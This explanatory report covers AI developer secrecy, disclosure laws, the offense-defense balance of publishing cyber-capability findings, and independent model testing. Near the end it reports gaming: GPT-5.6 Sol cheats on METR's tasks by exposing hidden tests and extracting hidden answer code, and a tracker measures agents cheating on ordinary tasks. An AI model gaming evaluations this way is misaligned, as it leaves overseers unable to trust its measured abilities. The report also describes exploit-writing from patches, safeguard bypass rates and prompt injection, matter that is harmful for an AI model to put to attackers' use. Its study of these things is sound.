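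The newest attempt to measure disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025). It uses 100 questions, such as whether a company discloses the compute used for the final training run, and gives the company a point for each one on which it discloses enough. Of these questions, 34 concern the ingredients of a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked companies to report on their own practices, but gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

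The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. According to Stanford University (2025), Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

Some of this fall comes from changes to the questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers updated them and made several harder to satisfy, so a company could disclose the same information as the year before and score lower. Some companies also clearly disclosed less. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

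The total score is a poor measure of how much a company hides about dangerous abilities, because a question about water use counts as much as one about risk tests, and a company that prepares its own report tends to score higher. The detailed results are more useful. Companies were most secretive about data, compute, and how people use their models. They tended to publish test results for both abilities and risks, but often without the prompts and code needed to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Publishing a model's weights doesn't ensure that a company discloses the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download models, but their total scores averaged 30.

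### Commercial and security motives

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, then gave The Verge an unusually direct account of the company's motives, saying that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

The reported motive at Google DeepMind was mostly commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing interviews with seven current and former researchers, reported that the laboratory had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers said that managers were reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared the paper would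 look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said that it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The accounts are anonymous and concern individual papers that outsiders can't read. But a six-month delay fits a commercial motive well, since it protects a lead over rivals and has no obvious connection to the time needed to fix a flaw.

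Security is also an unlikely reason for AI21's silence about compute. The figure it gave in 2024 was 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order, and no government was worried about a model of that size.

The unrepaired flaws are the clearest case of withholding information for security rather than commercial reasons. Anthropic reports the flaws to the people who can fix them, publishes a hash of the withheld details so they can be verified later, and sets a date for publishing the rest. A company protecting only a commercial secret would have no reason to do any of this. Training data and model size have no scheduled release date, and nobody needs them to make a repair.

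Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview itself is harder to establish. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, compared the decision with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI was worried in general terms about floods of machine-written text, whereas Anthropic had working attacks on real software. Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding the model. But Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and partners who used up their free credits would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of Opus 4.6. A model that expensive might have been hard to supply to everyone anyway. Security was probably the main reason, because the evidence of danger was specific and UK AISI confirmed much of it, but Anthropic's conduct doesn't rule out a shortage of computing power as a further reason.

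### Undisclosed models

A developer that announces a model but withholds it, as Anthropic did in April, at least lets people know that it exists. Developers also use models internally for a time before telling anyone about them, and outsiders can't easily measure how far ahead these undisclosed models are.

The most quoted estimate comes from *Under the Radar*, an article by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. It puts undisclosed models in early 2026 about two months ahead of the best public ones, but doesn't show how it calculated this. It mentions OpenAI's o3, which was released four months after the company announced it in December 2024, but the public knew about o3 during those months. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) has the same problem. Its example is an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics olympiad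 and would not be released for months, but OpenAI had made that result public. Both examples show how long a company may delay access to a model it has disclosed, rather than how long it keeps a model secret.

Mythos Preview allows a rough check of the two-month guess. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model. The public first got a model of that class with Fable 5 on 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use began. Two months falls between these figures and seems reasonable, but this is only one model. The same delay can also conceal more as progress speeds up. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, which measures in months how much more company insiders know than outsiders, notes that two months of information could eventually represent far more than it does now.

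Like Rosen and Covino, the institute worries that federal officials don't know what these models can do. It adds that an employee might misuse one, and that Lutnick's export letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing any controls. It offers the administration three options:

1. Interpret the voluntary framework to include undisclosed models.
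2. Require top companies to give agencies access to any such model that is covered or likely to be.
3. Have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models, including test scores and the computing power devoted to them. This could be compulsory or voluntary.

Each option would require a company to report a model as soon as it matched or beat the company's previous best on the government's classified test. The company could not avoid reporting by saying it never intended to release that version. But developers cannot run a classified test themselves, so they would have to submit every promising version or guess which ones qualified. Companies that train models continually might be sending something to the NSA every week. Monthly reports would be easier to manage and would still give officials far more information than they get now.

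None of these options would directly inform the public, because the institute wants the information to go to security agencies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, instead suggested that companies make public the rules they train models to follow, enough evidence for experts to judge how they manage risks, and who has access to the most powerful abilities. It accepted that a government might want some ambiguity about new capabilities for a while, but saw strong reasons to publish even sensitive information, since too much secrecy could cause mistrust between countries.

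### Laws that require disclosure

California came closest to that division when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice completed in July 2025.

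| Rule | What the public gets | What only officials get | What a developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its tests for catastrophic risk | Reports of serious incidents, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
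| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, among other filings | Much the same |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and reports, and serious incidents | From the summaries, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards; from the full reports, only what national security law requires |

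Under California's SB 53, a developer that redacts part of a required document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. This could eventually help outsiders distinguish commercial motives from security ones, because a company would have to say whether it was protecting a trade secret or national security. However, the developer makes the initial judgement and doesn't have to ask a security agency whether the danger is real. The rule also covers only documents that the law requires. Developers don't have to disclose a model's size under SB 53, so they can leave it out without explanation.

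European officials can get technical details that developers have disclosed less often since GPT-4. The AI Act requires developers to document details such as a model's size and training compute and to give them to the EU's AI Office on request, so the office may know a model's size when the model's American customers do not. Developers must also publish a summary of the training data.

Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets another party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model. The Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so Anthropic had probably deployed it and had to publish something about it. The company wrote that the model's system card covered tests under its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it had prepared for duties of this kind. The card went well beyond the legal minimum.

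SB 53 requires no public report on an undisclosed model, because nobody outside the company is using it. Every three months, normally, a large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. On that schedule, Mythos Preview could have gone from first internal use to public announcement between two summaries.

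## Whether published findings help attackers more than defenders

When Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could take over a Linux machine for under $2,000, criminals and system administrators could read the figure on the same day. Most of the disagreement about secrecy depends on whether such a finding helps the criminals more, a factual question that nobody has measured directly. But there is a good framework for thinking about it, and a lot of recent data on the related question of how quickly one developer catches up with another.

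### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, start from the observation that one publication can make both attackers and defenders more capable. Which side gains more depends on a few things that vary from field to field:

- Would each side have learned the same thing anyway? An attacker who would have found it next week gains only a week.
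- Can each side use the knowledge once it has it?
- Does a fix exist, or could defenders find one with a reasonable effort?
- How quickly and cheaply can the fix reach everybody who needs it?

Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers often find the flaw by themselves, the maker can usually write a patch, and users can install it over the internet. Publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus helps defenders less, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a patch. Publishing nuclear weapons research helps them even less, because there is hardly any defence to improve.

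Shevlane and Dafoe complained that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether they applied to AI. Machine-written propaganda, for example, exploits readers, and a software patch can't protect them. This warning applies less to the findings in dispute in 2026, which mostly concern hacking and so are more comparable to software flaws. The comparison still isn't exact, because a finding about a model rarely identifies a single flaw that one company can fix.

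### A rival four months behind

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can carry out a certain kind of attack. A hostile rival is four months behind and will then have the same ability. Defenders need three months to patch their systems, counting from the day they start. Two further numbers matter:

- *s* is the number of months that publication saves the rival.
- *d* is the number of months that silence delays the defenders' start.

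If the developer publishes at once, the rival is ready in month 4 − *s* and the defenders finish in month 3, so the defenders are exposed for *s* − 1 months. If the developer stays silent, the rival is ready in month 4 and the defenders finish in month *d* + 3, so they are exposed for *d* − 1 months. A negative number means no exposure.

| What the developer does | Rival is ready | Defenders finish | Months exposed |
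|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once, and the rival learns nothing useful | Month 4 | Month 3 | 0 |
| Publishes at once, and the rival saves two months | Month 2 | Month 3 | 1 |
| Tells nobody for two months, then warns defenders privately | Month 4 | Month 5 | 1 |
| Tells nobody until the rival attacks | Month 4 | Month 7 | 3 |
| Warns defenders privately at once, then publishes in month 3 | Month 3 or 4 | Month 3 | 0 |

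Withholding a finding gains useful time when publishing it would save the rival more than a month and defenders are already working on the problem, but it mostly delays defenders who don't yet know about the problem.

The four-month lag determines whether anyone is exposed at all, but it doesn't affect the choice between publishing and silence. Publishing is better if *d* is larger than *s*, and silence is better if it is smaller, whether the rival is four months behind or fourteen. The size of China's lag therefore cannot settle the argument over secrecy, though people cite it on both sides.

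The value of an early warning also depends on how long repairs take. If hospitals need a year instead of three months, they are exposed for eight months even if they are warned privately at once and the rival gets no help. If there is no fix, as is roughly the case with nuclear weapons, an early start gains the defenders nothing, and every month that silence delays the rival is a benefit with no offsetting loss.

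A private warning is the best option in the table, but this assumes that the developer or the government can reach all the defenders without reaching the rival. Rosen and Covino argue that limiting access to a model gives defenders an advantage only if agencies also share information well enough for people to patch in time. A water company without early access may learn of the danger from the newspapers, if at all, so a private warning to others does not help it.

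### From a test score to model weights

The values of *s* and *d* depend on what the developer publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between the insight, code and trained weights that AI research produces, because an attacker needs much less skill to use the weights than the insight. A test score alone gives an attacker less than any of these.

If a developer announces that its model solved 30 of 41 exploit-writing tasks, a rival already training models to write code learns that the effort pays off. It had probably guessed this, so the announcement likely saves it little work. A defender doesn't learn what to repair, but can use the score to justify hiring people or replacing an old system, which it might not otherwise have done. If the developer also publishes the target and the cost, this helps a gang budget for an attack, but it also lets a hospital work out whether it has become cheap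 enough to attack.

A description of an attack saves an attacker work. Carlini and colleagues explained how they set Mythos Preview to look for flaws, and anyone with a capable model could copy the set-up the same day. Defenders could also copy it and run it on their own code, so the benefit was fairly even. By contrast, publishing the prompts that Amazon's researchers used to get round Fable 5's safeguards would mainly have helped people who wanted to use them. Only Anthropic could write the new classifier, and it needed a private report to do so.

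A working exploit saves attackers the time it would take to build one. The software's maker benefits greatly from seeing it, but can see it in private. Before there is a patch, other defenders can use the code to test whether they are vulnerable, but they gain little else from it. Immediate publication is therefore hard to justify unless attackers are already using the exploit.

Releasing a model's weights can eliminate the lag for anyone with the computers to run it. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant described users of Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could remove the limits on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Defenders get the same model and can run it without sending their code to another company. But nobody can recall the weights if they turn out to help attackers more.

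Z.ai was more careful with the next version, GLM-5.3. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. During that time, criminals could read the scores but couldn't download the model, and defenders had a short warning that it was coming. If a company releases the weights and suppresses the scores, criminals can download the model and defenders don't get that warning.

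### Physicists, codebreakers, virologists and GPT-2

The physicists of 1939 and 1940 are the usual example of secrecy that worked, but one of their publications may have done harm. Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris not to publish its count of the neutrons released by fission. Joliot published it in the spring of 1939, and before the end of April two scientists in Hamburg had written to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives. The count was closer to a capability finding than to a method. Publishing it probably hastened the German programme, though perhaps only by weeks, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and had already published their discovery.

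Withholding the American graphite measurement seems to have achieved more. Mark and Scher quote Arvin Quist, a historian of classification, who notes that the Germans never obtained enough heavy water for the key experiments and thinks their programme might have gone quite differently had they seen the American result. Some historians are less sure, because the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle suspected that impurities had spoiled the graphite test, and army officials may have preferred heavy water because of cost. In any case, conditions favoured secrecy more than they usually do today, because few people could make the measurement and no defenders needed it to patch anything.

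Adversaries can also learn from a halt in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had stopped appearing in American and British journals, inferred a secret bomb project, and wrote to Stalin. Foreign analysts can notice just as easily when a government testing centre stops publishing.

The dispute over cryptography in the 1970s began when academics started publishing work in a field that had mostly been confined to intelligence agencies. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society, warning that a forthcoming conference might break arms export rules. The researchers presented their papers anyway. The most important ideas concerned public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key and which later protected online shopping and banking. British government cryptographers had found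 much the same method by 1973 and kept it secret, but academics found it independently only about four years later.

One secret from that decade lasted much longer. By 1974, IBM's designers knew of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, but kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. They strengthened their own cipher against it, and that cipher became an American standard. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. Secrecy had kept the attack from other people for some fifteen years, but designers who hadn't heard of it went on inventing ciphers that it could break, such as the Japanese cipher FEAL. This case matches the worked example with a large *s* and a large *d*. The agencies, which both broke foreign codes and protected American ones, had reason to favor this tradeoff, but users of the weaker ciphers did not.

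The H5N1 papers come closest to this argument, because officials tried to have the findings published without the methods. By 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced versions of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Health officials and vaccine researchers in several countries wanted those details, partly to look for the same mutations in wild birds, but there was no system for passing the details to the right people. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, the board reversed itself in March after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared by June.

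The compromise failed because there was no private channel, and the best row of the table depends on having one. As far as anyone knows, no one has used the papers to make a weapon. That is mildly reassuring, but few people have both the skill and the wish to do so, and the lack of known misuse in virology is weak evidence that it is safe to publish findings any competent programmer could use.

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper and samples showing what its text-writing model GPT-2 could do, but released the weights of only a small version. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. By August two students at Brown University had reproduced the full model and put their version online, a replication that Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss. Withholding the weights therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months. The published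 paper certainly helped the students, but so did the general availability of the methods, and they only had to copy a known design. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by the time of the full release, which could equally mean that caution gave people time to prepare or that the model had never been very dangerous.

### Disclosing flaws when a model can read the patch

Anthropic reports flaws privately and publishes them later, which is the standard compromise in computer security, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Google's Project Zero team generally allows the maker of the affected product 90 days, while the CERT Coordination Center allows 45. The private report lets the maker start on a fix at once, and the deadline discourages delay, since some makers did nothing when they faced no publicity. Since 2025 Project Zero has also named the affected product within about a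 week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

The procedure can be fast. Anthropic described a project early in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 of them highly severe and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. But Firefox has paid engineers and updates itself. Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects were still unrepaired in November. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that even where fixes exist, problems of distribution, capacity and cost can delay their adoption. Many defenders are therefore likely to need more than three months.

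Releasing a patch can help attackers, and AI has made this problem much worse. A patch shows which lines of code were wrong, so an attacker can work backwards from it and attack people who haven't installed it. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built eight working exploits by itself. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control. Attackers were already quick. Digital Today, a Korean outlet, cites two cases from 2026 in which they exploited flaws in AI development tools about 20 hours and less than 10 hours after disclosure.

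Restricting the best models no longer stops attackers from turning published fixes into exploits. On 29 October, *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, summarised a test of GLM-5.3, a downloadable model. The model turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

These results, which concern software patches, are the best available evidence that publication can help attackers more than defenders. They give software makers a good reason to shorten the time between posting a fix and delivering it. But they don't show that anyone was attacked because a laboratory or a government had published a model's score. A defender who reads about these model capabilities also has a reason to install updates the same day.

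### How soon others matched Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI tested both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) judged that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. On the institute's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5.

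Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were probably less equal than the institute's first results suggest, because it had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial plant. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put the version that Anthropic's partners received about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The difference was in writing exploits, as Epoch AI thought that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software,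 and raised four false alarms.

OpenAI cannot have trained GPT-5.5 in the sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, so the published findings contributed nothing important to it. According to The Decoder, UK AISI sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in AI. If so, competent developers will reach it whether or not anyone tells them it is possible, and *s* is small for a bare finding. This inference rests on two American companies near the frontier, though, and a weaker developer that was undecided about where to spend its money might learn more.

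### How far behind the open and Chinese models are

Most of the strongest open-weights models are Chinese, so estimates of the two lags overlap heavily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matched each open model to the earlier closed model it resembled and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

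| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag for hacking at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier. A lag of roughly half a year for hacking seems a fair summary.

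But we can't infer from the lag behind the models of early 2026 when an open model will match Mythos Preview, and AISI expressly declined to predict that. A rival that is four months behind on ordinary tasks can be much further behind on the ones that worry governments most. In the joint British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on a benchmark of exploits for the Chrome browser, and Kimi K3 trailed them by a wide margin, The Decoder reported.

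The simulated networks had no one defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks may be harder. But a low price per attempt helps attackers. Running the long attack once cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker using the weaker DeepSeek model can afford many more attempts.

None of these figures measures the effect of publishing findings. The lag depends on everything that helps a developer catch up, including published research, chips, hired staff, theft, and distillation from a leader's answers. Isolating the effect of findings would require knowing how long the lag would have been had the leader's test results stayed secret, which no one can observe. Epoch AI's October estimate was slightly longer than UK AISI's in July, but the difference does not show that CAISI's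 silence since June slowed Chinese developers. The two groups used different tests on different models, and American developers kept publishing throughout.

The lags also apply only to models that the public can obtain. A foreign intelligence service may have better ones that it doesn't announce, and a gang may be slow to use even a free one. Direct evidence that publication helps attackers might be a seized plan that cites a published result, or a rise in attacks on a type of target soon after a finding about it appeared. No such case has come to light, but this is only weak evidence against the fear of publication, since attackers seldom explain how they chose their targets.

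### Whether restriction harmed defenders

Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the administration's restrictions in June wasted the time that American defenders had. In Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Adversaries will eventually have a model like Mythos, whether they build it, steal it or find a way round an American model's safeguards.
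2. Until then, defenders can use the American models to repair software before anyone attacks it.
3. The restrictions took those models away from defenders or made their supply uncertain.
4. The country therefore used up part of its head start without making repairs.

Ferren would give as many defenders as possible access to the models, even if some malicious users got access too. The White House reportedly changed course because unauthorised people had got access to restricted models and users could sometimes bypass the safeguards on public ones. If attackers already had access, denying it to everyone else did less to protect the lead. Ferren still supports tighter controls on chips for China, and wants the government to help pay for security work when companies will not.

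The outage lasted 19 days. Ferren puts the Chinese lag at three to eight months, so defenders would have lost between 8 and 21 percent of that window if they could do nothing without Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But they could still do a good deal, since many of the experts who protested in June already used other models. Ferren gives no count of flaws that went unrepaired because of the directive.

The public data can't show how much the directive set defenders back, because Epoch AI's count of serious flaws ends before it. At 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview, the number on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Defenders were evidently using their access, though the increase may have come as much from heavier spending as from a better model. Anthropic's own figures suggest that the main shortage was of people to make repairs, since reports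 were arriving far faster than maintainers fixed the flaws. A short interruption in finding flaws may therefore have done little harm, and maintainers with a backlog might even have welcomed it.

Ferren's argument is about access to models, and it is less persuasive when applied to published findings. Defenders who lose a model take longer to make repairs because they have lost the means of doing the work. Withholding a finding does little harm to defenders who have already started, though others may start late or not at all. The officials who silenced CAISI therefore did the least harm to the large companies already in the partner programmes, and the most to smaller organisations that depended on public reports to learn that they had repairs to make.

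## What independent measurement could still show about frontier progress

In late 2026, small organisations that had relied on CAISI's reports could still learn a good deal about frontier models from groups outside government. Several groups test models that are on sale and publish what they find. Anyone can pay to use these models, so the groups need neither a clearance nor a developer's permission. But they can't test models that companies don't sell, and some of their tests no longer work well on the best models.

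### Tests that need only a paid account

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is best known for a measure called the time horizon. Its staff calculate it as follows:

1. They time skilled people on a large set of software tasks.
2. They have a model attempt the same tasks.
3. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results, relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the time people needed.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

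A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers publicly available models, and METR attributes the gaps and delays in the list to its own limited capacity. The list still depends on which models companies choose to sell. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January but re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026).

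METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can check its work, which they can't do with the government's classified benchmark. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's staff have also found faults, and in March METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and that the choice of analysis mattered more as models solved more of the tasks.

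On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to press reports that Faisal (2026) relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on these. In one, the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments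 less well than people did.

Critics had long complained that the time horizon overstates what models can do, because a computer can check the answers to METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that real research work is messier and that the gap between the charts and reality is growing. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, compared with a week on METR's tasks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimated the human times and judged success on its own staff's work. But the difference is more than tenfold, so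 Naam is probably right that readers should not treat METR's horizon as a forecast of how long an agent can work unsupervised in an office.

The ARC Prize Foundation, another nonprofit, sets puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge and that models have found hard. Its staff verify scores by running the models themselves on puzzles they have not published. They call these puzzles "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers, where the developer could keep them for training. The foundation also reports the cost per puzzle, which helps readers tell a better model from one that used more computing power.

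ARC Prize can also test an unreleased model if the developer agrees. In December 2024 it verified that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles. Four months later OpenAI released a different version, which scored at most 53 percent in the tests that ARC Prize could complete. Both scores were accurate, but the preview's score did not describe the released product.

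### How models behave

The start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon from mid-November. Most of the tests measure how models behave and how well their safeguards hold, so they complement METR's and ARC Prize's tests of ability. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. The rate ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

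Some headline figures understate the risk from an attacker who can try more than once. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons failed in 1.4 percent of single attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7 percent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 15 attempts would get through at least once 19 percent of the time with Astra and about 59 percent with Neon. Gray Swan's testers also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

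Gray Swan keeps its test items private and publishes the scores, as CAISI could do with its own tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It has developed 12 new benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia, which also makes models, but it doesn't seem to have favoured Nvidia as a result. An Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. An attack on it succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3 percent of the time.

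### Estimates from published scores and satellite images

Epoch AI, the research group that estimated how far Chinese and open models lag, does not need to run every test itself. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, some of which it runs and some of which other testers or the developers report. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is

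score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and about 27 percent on one with a difficulty of 160. Epoch AI's analysts find the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit the observed scores. They can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. They learn almost nothing about which strong model is better from a benchmark that all of them pass, so the index needs a steady supply of harder ones. Any error in the scores that developers report also affects the index.

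Epoch AI estimates computing power from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its analysts count and measure the cooling equipment outside a data centre to estimate how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much electricity its chips can use. A building that needs as much power as a city is hard to hide. But the images only show how much computing a site could do, so analysts can't tell from them what the company uses it for.

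### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6, METR (2026) published an evaluation of the Sol version. METR got three very different estimates of Sol's time horizon, depending on how it treated cheating.

METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of doing the task. In some of its intermediate submissions, Sol included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on its standard set-up.

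Suppose ten tasks each take a person 40 hours. A model solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails the other two. The table shows how each rule affects the result in this example and METR's real estimate for Sol.

| How testers treat cheating | Success in the example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
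| They discard those attempts | 3 of 5 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 8 of 10 | Over 270 hours | None reported |

In the example, the model's horizon is below 40 hours if cheating counts as failure, and above 40 hours if cheating counts as success or is discarded. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval under that rule ends at more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three values robust.

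This uncertainty came from METR's tasks, not from OpenAI's secrecy. METR had the final version of Sol, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw written reasoning, which customers don't normally see. An outsider with a paid account would have faced the same problem with less information. To reduce the uncertainty, METR would have needed more long tasks and fewer ways to cheat.

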